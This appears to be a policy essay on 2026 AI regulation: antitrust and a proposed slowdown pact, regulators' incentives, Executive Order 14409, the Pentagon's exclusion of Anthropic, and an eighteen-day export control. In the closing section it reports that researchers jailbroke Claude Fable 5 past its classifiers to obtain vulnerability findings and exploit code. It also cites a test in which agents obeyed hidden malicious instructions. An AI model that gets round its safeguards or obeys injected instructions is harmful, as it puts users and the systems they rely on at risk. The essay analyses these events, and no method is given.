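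The companies had been unsure about antitrust law for some time. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they only tested models already on the market, possibly because of antitrust concerns. In April 2026 those two firms and Google were sharing information about attempts to copy their models, but still did not know how much they could legally share. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry that February into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to ProMarket.

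An antitrust waiver limited to discussions of safety would let companies compare test results or warn one another about a dangerous fault. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader exemption, for a coordinated slowdown, that AI companies had raised with Congress and regulators. As the headline shows, the administration objected that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competition. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted their sincerity because they were asking for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

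A company that believed AI was dangerous might, without contradiction, want eventual regulation and an agreement in the meantime. But a company that wanted less competition would also ask for both.

Competition lawyers have mostly opposed an antitrust exemption. Most of the experts asked about one for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred agency guidance, such as the letters in which the Justice Department tells firms whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One expert recalled that industries had often used safety as cover for standards that restricted competition. Another preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it once it stops being useful, while a statute might outlast its purpose. An exemption that Congress passed during an AI scare would also be an emergency measure, and the companies it protected would be its likely defenders. In *4 Paths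 To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law already gives companies more room to cooperate than the debate over an exemption suggests.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this broke section 1 of the Sherman Act. They claim the agreement made their AI subscriptions worth less than they would have been. They want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

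The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation, and Lehane confirmed the talks the next day. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the arrangement was legally risky.

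In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had forbidden one another to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court could likewise refuse to consider whether an agreement between AI firms to slow development would improve safety.

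The plaintiffs will find it harder to prove an agreement about speed. Altman promised to copy Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. Executives who say they share a view have not necessarily made a deal, although several weeks of private talks make one more plausible. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the products were worse than they would otherwise have been. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were probably improving at twice the earlier rate, which will not help the plaintiffs, though in principle progress might have been faster still. The case was eleven weeks old in early December 2026, and a judge often takes longer than that to decide whether such a complaint can go forward.

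Fortune reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Such an objection would be very unlikely to succeed. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to lobby together, even if they hope to damage a rival. The case concerned a campaign by railway companies for laws that would hurt long-distance trucking, a rivalry that Stigler later studied.

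AI companies therefore take a serious legal risk if they agree among themselves to slow down, but hardly any if they jointly ask the government to order a slowdown. An emergency control could let them slow down together lawfully. That would give them a reason to want one even if they were sincere about the danger, and perhaps a reason to regret its end.

### From a voluntary accord to proposed legislation

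The White House chose a lighter approach. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google and Meta were among the signers and that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it did, newcomers would have to follow rules that the incumbents had helped to write, though undemanding rules would not be much of a barrier.

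In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further in November and outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. He claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), who wants stricter rules than Amodei does, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

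Amodei wanted the federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the law. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask for either, since large firms usually prefer one national rule and some immunity for following it. But uncertain liability is a greater threat to a small firm than to one with $131 billion, so these positions are only moderate evidence of good faith.

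Embedded evaluators could become a larger barrier to new entrants than the state laws. The fee would be manageable, since METR needed only a small team to assess Anthropic. But few organisations can do this work, and the leading labs have already started working with them. If a law required every frontier developer to have evaluators before training its next model, an entrant might have to wait until some were available. Legislators could avoid this by letting a newcomer begin training while it waited, or by paying to train more evaluators.

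The speed limit would matter more to the leaders, because it would in effect cap automated research. If it also bound followers, the leader's head start would lengthen, as in the table. The effect on competition depends on where legislators set the threshold and whether they move it as the frontier advances.

### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

American labs could also gain from rules aimed at foreign competitors. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the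 models later would take years. They wanted the government to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

Some evidence supports the security concern. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were on average twelve times as likely as agents running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Newer Chinese models may be better. A developer could also deliberately hide a fault in a model, and a buyer cannot tell from inspecting the weights how the model will behave in every situation.

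American labs that charge for access would benefit most obviously, because they would no longer face cheap Chinese competition for government-related work. A contractor might stop using Chinese models altogether to avoid running two systems, which would extend the effect beyond the ban. American open-weight developers, which are often the entrants that other AI rules threaten, would gain too. Large companies would be among the losers, and they can organise against the proposal more easily than households could.

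None of this shows that American labs were behind the report, but they have a stake in the wider policy. In his November essay, Amodei supports three bills that are meant to restrain China's AI industry and would slow some of Anthropic's competitors. Whatever its origin, a ban justified by rivalry with China could last as long as the old sanctions emergencies.

A rule requiring every model to be tested for the same weaknesses, whatever country it came from, would deal with easily hijacked agents and give American developers less protection. It would not catch a fault that someone had hidden well enough to pass the tests. That risk may justify excluding a model from a power station or a weapons contractor because of who made it, but the case is much weaker for an app that books holiday homes.

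## Why security agencies and licensing bodies may keep controls

Firms can lobby over a control, but officials usually decide whether to end it, and they may have their own reasons to keep it even if every developer opposes it. Private licensing bodies have a more obvious motive, since developers pay them only while the law makes their approval useful.

### Blame for disasters and for delays

If an official lifts a restriction and criminals use the newly available model to shut down hospitals, journalists will soon find out who signed the order, but nobody can name the people who would have been helped by a useful product that never appeared because the official kept the restriction.

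Suppose lifting a restriction creates a 1% chance of an accident costing $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. Keeping it costs the public $500 million in products that arrive late or not at all, so the public would be better off without it. But the official who decides will hear about the whole cost of an accident and perhaps a tenth of the cost of delay. The official therefore weighs $100 million against $50 million and keeps the restriction. The official would have a reason to lift it only after hearing about more than a fifth of the cost of delay.

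Drug approval is the usual example of why regulators may keep controls. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who had held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. She deserved the medal, but regulators don't get similar recognition for approving a good drug a year early.

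The imbalance is smaller when a control takes away something people already use, as when the export-control letter of June 2026 cut off access to two Anthropic models.

### What secrecy hides

Someone who wants a security control lifted has to show that the danger has passed, but the agency that runs the control may hold most of the evidence. A developer might learn its own model's score on a classified test but not its rivals' scores, so it could not show that the agency had treated it unfairly. Members of Congress may be allowed to read the results but not to discuss them in public.

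Even contracts can be hard to see. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept, a news site, had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in a July letter that the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI while releasing no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse.

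Secrecy can also weaken a control, because an agency that cannot publish its best evidence has to ask judges or legislators to trust it, and they may stop doing so.

### Budgets, staff and early access

*Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), by the economist and former Pentagon analyst William Niskanen, is the classic account of why agencies grow. Niskanen assumed that officials want larger budgets because pay, promotion and influence tend to rise with them. A legislature knows roughly what an agency's work is worth to it but not what the work costs, and it has no other supplier. The agency can therefore make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a large amount of work for a large budget.

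For example, suppose that a licensing office reviews Q models a year at a cost of $0.6 million each. The reviews are worth Q − 0.01Q² million dollars in total, so each extra one is worth less than the one before. The public gains most when the last review is worth exactly what it costs:

1 − 0.02Q = 0.6, so Q = 20

The office can keep expanding until the total value of its work only just covers its budget:

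Q − 0.01Q² = 0.6Q, so Q = 40

| | Reviews a year | Total value ($m) | Budget ($m) | Net gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the public | 20 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Largest budget the legislature would accept | 40 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The office does twice as much as it should, and the last few reviews are worth only about $0.2 million each. Real legislatures have more control, because they can audit an agency or ask another one for a second opinion. Niskanen later emphasized the total budget less and the part that officials can spend as they like more.

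Early access to models may matter more to a security agency than money does. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects sensitive American ones, could use a model that is good at finding software flaws for both tasks. A review before release would give it access to such a model before its adversaries. But the agency would have nothing to review if developers stopped building models, so this gives it a reason to prefer a permanent review to a permanent ban.

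A new control does not enlarge every agency. Tom's Hardware reports that the New York Times found the Trump administration had sidelined the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tested models that developers shared voluntarily. In remarks that PYMNTS relayed from Politico, former Biden adviser Saif Khan complained that the government had begun approving models without hiring the experts it needed. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials take every chance to add staff.

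### Expertise and future jobs

Few people can test frontier models, so an agency may have to hire from the companies that build them. Its staff can often earn much more by moving to those companies, and an official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer. However, a complicated control makes the official's knowledge of it more valuable, so the official has a reason to keep the control and even to enforce it strictly.

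Evidence from finance is mixed on whether the prospect of a new job makes people judge companies more leniently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, by Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), examined lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. But *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016), found that credit analysts tended to give inflated ratings to companies that were about to hire them.

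A lawyer can impress many possible employers by winning cases, while a credit analyst who moves to a company they rated has only that employer to please. Someone who reviews AI developers would have only a handful of frontier developers as possible employers, so they might behave more like the analyst.

### Agencies that give work away or protect their reputation

Agencies also turn down work. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that managers often value their agency's autonomy more than its size. He described how J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement because Hoover feared it would corrupt agents. Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials gain little from a budget that mostly pays for routine work, and would rather pass that work to someone else and keep the interesting policy questions.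 Security officials might feel the same about licence applications from start-ups, but if they handed the job to a private body, the control could continue after they lost interest in it.

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, explains officials' behavior by their concern for reputation rather than, as Niskanen did, for their budget. Officials want scientists, doctors, companies and Congress to think them competent. Approving a dangerous drug would damage that reputation, and an approval is hard to take back, so they have good reason to wait for more evidence. But a delay that experts consider pointless also damages it. In a 2002 study of approval times, Carpenter found that the agency decided faster on drugs for diseases with more news coverage and richer patient groups. AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in October 1988,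 and later that month the agency announced faster procedures for life-threatening illnesses.

These theories predict different behavior from an AI review office that has gone three years without finding a dangerous model. An office that mainly wanted a larger budget would look for more kinds of model to test, while one that mainly wanted a reputation for accuracy might narrow its reviews before outside experts began to dismiss its warnings. Narrowing is more likely if outsiders can check whether the warnings were right, which is difficult when the tests are classified.

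### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an AI executive order to which several of these incentives apply. He had planned to sign it in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly because technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the signed version as narrower. According to Lawfare, one worry about the earlier version was that voluntary review could turn into licensing and let China take the lead. The industry's influence therefore weakened the control at this stage.

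The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a process for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures what a model can do in cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies.
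3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as utilities.

Just Security notes that the order does not give a purpose for the 30 days, though press reports suggested that officials would use them to find and fix vulnerabilities. The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order does not limit how long partners can have a model before the public does, so a public launch could slip by more than a month. Soon after the signing, lawyers advised developers to consider leaving time for government access in their release plans, as in Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

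The NSA has more power than is usual in a voluntary programme. Its director decides which models the government should see, and the agency is likely to be among the first to use them. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the director had set the threshold based on the danger the models pose or on the agency's wish to see them.

The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability, so an entrant with a modest model has nothing to submit. An entrant close to the frontier may find the process harder than incumbents do, because it may have no staff with security clearances and no other product to sell while it waits. Open-weight developers would have particular trouble with a staged release, since any partner could pass on the weights.

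Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stressed this clause and described the programme as an "early look" at powerful models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* agrees that the clause rules out an FDA equivalent for AI, but argues that a benchmark able to detect dangerous models is what a mandatory system would need. A later Congress could add the obligation with a short statute.

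The order has no end date, so by default it stays in legal force. Any president can revoke it without a vote in Congress, which would make it easier to end than a statute.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the same order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. AI models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may waste effort looking for the same one. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the searches, check that reported flaws are real and decide which repairs are most urgent. By September the Treasury was managing it with the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and others (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026).

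Gold Eagle is voluntary for companies and restricts nobody, but it gives agencies an ongoing task that they can do better if they see new models early. If a future government proposed to end the reviews, officials could object, perhaps correctly, that hospitals and banks would lose a warning system.

The administration reportedly finished the framework for the reviews in early August but did not publish it. The text was still secret in October, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

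### Is this already licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the programme is voluntary only in name. It relies on what happened after the signing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed its export control on Anthropic. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose identities the government knew. Altman called this bad news and promised to work towards a general release. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a general release.

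OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen another developer lose access to its market. A company in that position would probably comply whether or not the order called the process voluntary. For a developer planning a launch, it is therefore largely right to call the process licensing. In one respect it is worse than an ordinary licence, because a rejected licence applicant can usually read the criteria and appeal, while Section 5 of the order creates no right that a developer could enforce in court.

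The evidence that the system will last is weaker. OpenAI waited twelve days between the limited release and the reported clearance, but no law requires the next developer to wait. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and political opponent of the administration, wants Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily if courts can review the decision.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A published benchmark could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Test results may also reveal unrepaired flaws or trade secrets. But none of this justifies hiding which models the framework covers, how long a review can take or how a developer can challenge a decision, since the government can publish these rules without revealing the tests.

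Voluntary review has advantages over a hasty statute. Officials can change the tests as models improve and drop the programme if it finds nothing useful. This flexibility would help more if outsiders could see what the reviews found.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after they failed to agree on a contract. In procurement law, a supply-chain risk is roughly the danger that someone will tamper with a product the government relies on. The measure was narrower than a ban on a model, but officials imposed it quickly, citing an urgent danger, and most of it was still in force eight months later.

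In July 2025 the Pentagon picked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude, the company's main model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

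The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a supply-chain risk or to declare its technology essential to national security and compel it to supply the military. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. The formal supply-chain risk designation came on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the justification, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

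Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | Procurement provision (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. |
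| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation remains in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Michael's four-page memorandum was the government's entire rationale. Michael warned in it that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair hearing. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier.

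The appeals court majority applied a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains its reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions for ever, so a company could create a risk even with good intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such interference (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

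The Pentagon's concern has some merit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan properly if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. But that is mainly a reason to choose another supplier, and it does not obviously justify a label that also keeps Claude out of other companies' military work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that letting the decision stand would put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In the meantime the Pentagon can lift the exclusion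 itself. The 2018 law requires an annual review, but the head of the agency that imposed the exclusion conducts it.

### Who gained from the exclusion

Anthropic's rivals won a good deal of Pentagon work. On 1 May the Pentagon cleared eight firms to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Oracle joined the list a few hours after the others (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) attributes Anthropic's absence to the dispute over military restrictions. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal at the end of August.

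Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He claimed that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had negotiated with Anthropic and written the case against it, so he had reason to present the change as a success. He also argued that the Pentagon should never have depended on a single model, which is sensible but supports adding suppliers more than excluding one. According to the Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about two months later than planned.

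Nothing in this record shows that the rivals caused the exclusion. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and four technology trade associations filed another, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A firm might dislike a precedent that could later hurt it and still welcome the contracts. But the rivals now have the work, and they would lose some of it if Anthropic returned.

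The Pentagon's own interest explains the exclusion better. Keeping it shows every other supplier what may happen if they refuse, and lifting it would suggest that Anthropic had been right. But the government has not acted as one body, and an agency's desire for the best model can weaken a control as well as sustain one. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the NSA began using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, in April. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had declared the company a risk a month earlier.

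### Credit-rating agencies after 1975

Governments can also leave checking to private firms, as the SEC did with credit ratings, which are judgements of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 it let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings. Only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies counted, because a broker might otherwise have found someone to give any bond a good rating. SEC staff recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

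Other regulators then used the label in their own rules on money-market funds, insurers and pension funds. Companies had little reason to pay for a rating that did not count under these rules. A new agency needed national recognition to get the label, but could hardly win that recognition without the label. SEC staff gave approval by letter, with no formal criteria in the rules and no deadline for an answer.

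| Date | Recognised agencies | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3 | SEC staff recognised the three established firms |
| 1983 | 5 | Two newcomers had joined |
| End of 2000 | 3 | Two more had joined, but mergers had absorbed all four newcomers |
| 2005 | 5 | Staff had recognised two more firms after the Enron scandal |
| Mid-2008 | 10 | A 2006 law had set criteria and a timetable for applications |

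The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that credit rating agencies were in effect selling regulatory licences. A rating could be worth buying even if it gave investors no new information, because the rules allowed them to hold the rated bond. SEC staff who feared approving a careless newcomer could protect the incumbent agencies by leaving applications unanswered, so the incumbents did not have to lobby them for this protection.

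The label cannot explain all of the incumbents' success. Moody's and Standard & Poor's already led the market before 1975, and investors like familiar rating scales. In 2010, after the agencies had given high ratings to many mortgage securities that failed, Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. A decade later, the three largest firms still issued more than 90% of ratings. Opening the list and weakening the requirement may have come too late to change the market much, or the requirement may never have mattered as much as its critics thought.

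### California's verification organisations and auditors

California's 2026 laws on independent verification organisations and AI auditors raise the same problem for AI. Verification organisations are private bodies that certify whether a developer or its model meets a safety standard. Auditors examine whether a company has complied with particular rules.

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, a 2025 forerunner of the verification law, made certification optional. The attorney general would approve the private certifiers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some injury lawsuits. A certificate would be worth buying only while developers feared those lawsuits, so a verification organisation would have a reason to oppose any reform that also protected uncertified developers.

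AB 1405, an auditor bill from the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law. Demand for these audits depends on other laws that require them. An early version of SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Any auditors who had already hired staff for the work would have lost that market, and could be expected to fight the repeal of a similar requirement.

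Enrolment protects established auditors less than the SEC's old system protected the rating agencies, because a newcomer does not have to convince officials that it already has a national reputation. But if developers can choose from a long list of approved firms, they may pick the most lenient, which is what the SEC wanted to prevent in 1975. A short list makes that harder but gives each approved firm more to lose if the requirement ends.

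METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, so evaluators can work without fees from the companies they examine. A verifier funded by fees may still be honest, and after a few years it would know more about failures in new models than most legislators. If it recommended keeping the verification requirement, legislators would need to see the failures it had found and how many of them the developers had missed.

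## The eighteen-day control on Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed an emergency control on a frontier model for the first time. Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models worldwide, and the government lifted the control eighteen days later. The quick reversal counts against the ratchet argument, although officials kept some of the influence they had gained while the control was in force.

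### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that blocked requests resembling hacking. A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

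Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

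Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official told the same reporters that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models, and that the Commerce Department set the 90-minute deadline. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei on President Trump's orders, told him to resolve the problem fast and warned him that a letter was coming.

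The accounts disagree about whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem. Ninety minutes would probably not have been enough in any case, since the company and the government later spent about two weeks on the fix.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

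The US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Swire, an expert quoted by Scientific American, had also concluded that the administration was using export law to stop Americans as well as foreigners from using the models.

### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the government's case in public. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises it, a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the government had used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the episode by pausing access.

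Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. It gave the same tasks to other models, and every one could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside researchers agreed. A group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, wrote to Lutnick that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at this work, SC Media reports. In their view, the jailbreak allowed secure code review, which defenders do every day. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

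The comparison with other models shows that Amazon's example gave attackers little they did not already have, but not what else the same technique might have made possible. Because Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, officials had some reason to treat a jailbreak of it more seriously than the same jailbreak of a weaker model. Anthropic answered that the technique had not exposed any of those stronger abilities, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

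The public evidence supports the researchers' view of how serious Amazon's finding was. It is less clear whether a short pause would have been a reasonable precaution while officials checked for something worse.

### What is known about Amazon's motive

Amazon had conflicting interests in the outcome. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, so it stood to lose if the control damaged the company. It also supplied Anthropic with computing power and offered Claude to its own cloud customers, so it lost business while the models were offline. On the other hand, Amazon develops its own AI models, which compete with Claude. As a large cloud provider, it also had to worry about attacks on its own systems and those of its customers.

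Most of what is known about Jassy's calls comes from two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. They said he raised the jailbreak in passing and told Bessent he was worried about every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's. Amazon said only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it keeps such discussions private. None of this shows that Jassy asked for an export control, and Herrera and Nolan write that it is unclear whether he expected one.

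The idea that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor is therefore an inference from its position, and a weak one, because Amazon had so much to lose from Anthropic's troubles. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also depends on whether the company's action changed the policy, and there is reason to doubt that it did. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model, and officials had approved the list. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off one telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode had damaged officials' trust in it.

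Even without Amazon's help, the NSA might have got its control a few weeks later. Jassy's call probably affected the timing, and Amazon's report gave officials a specific fault to cite.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that broader public restrictions often follow these letters.

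Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations allow the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

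The second ground was narrower than the order, which covered every foreign national, including a Canadian lawyer or a French engineer at Anthropic. Mayer Brown accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

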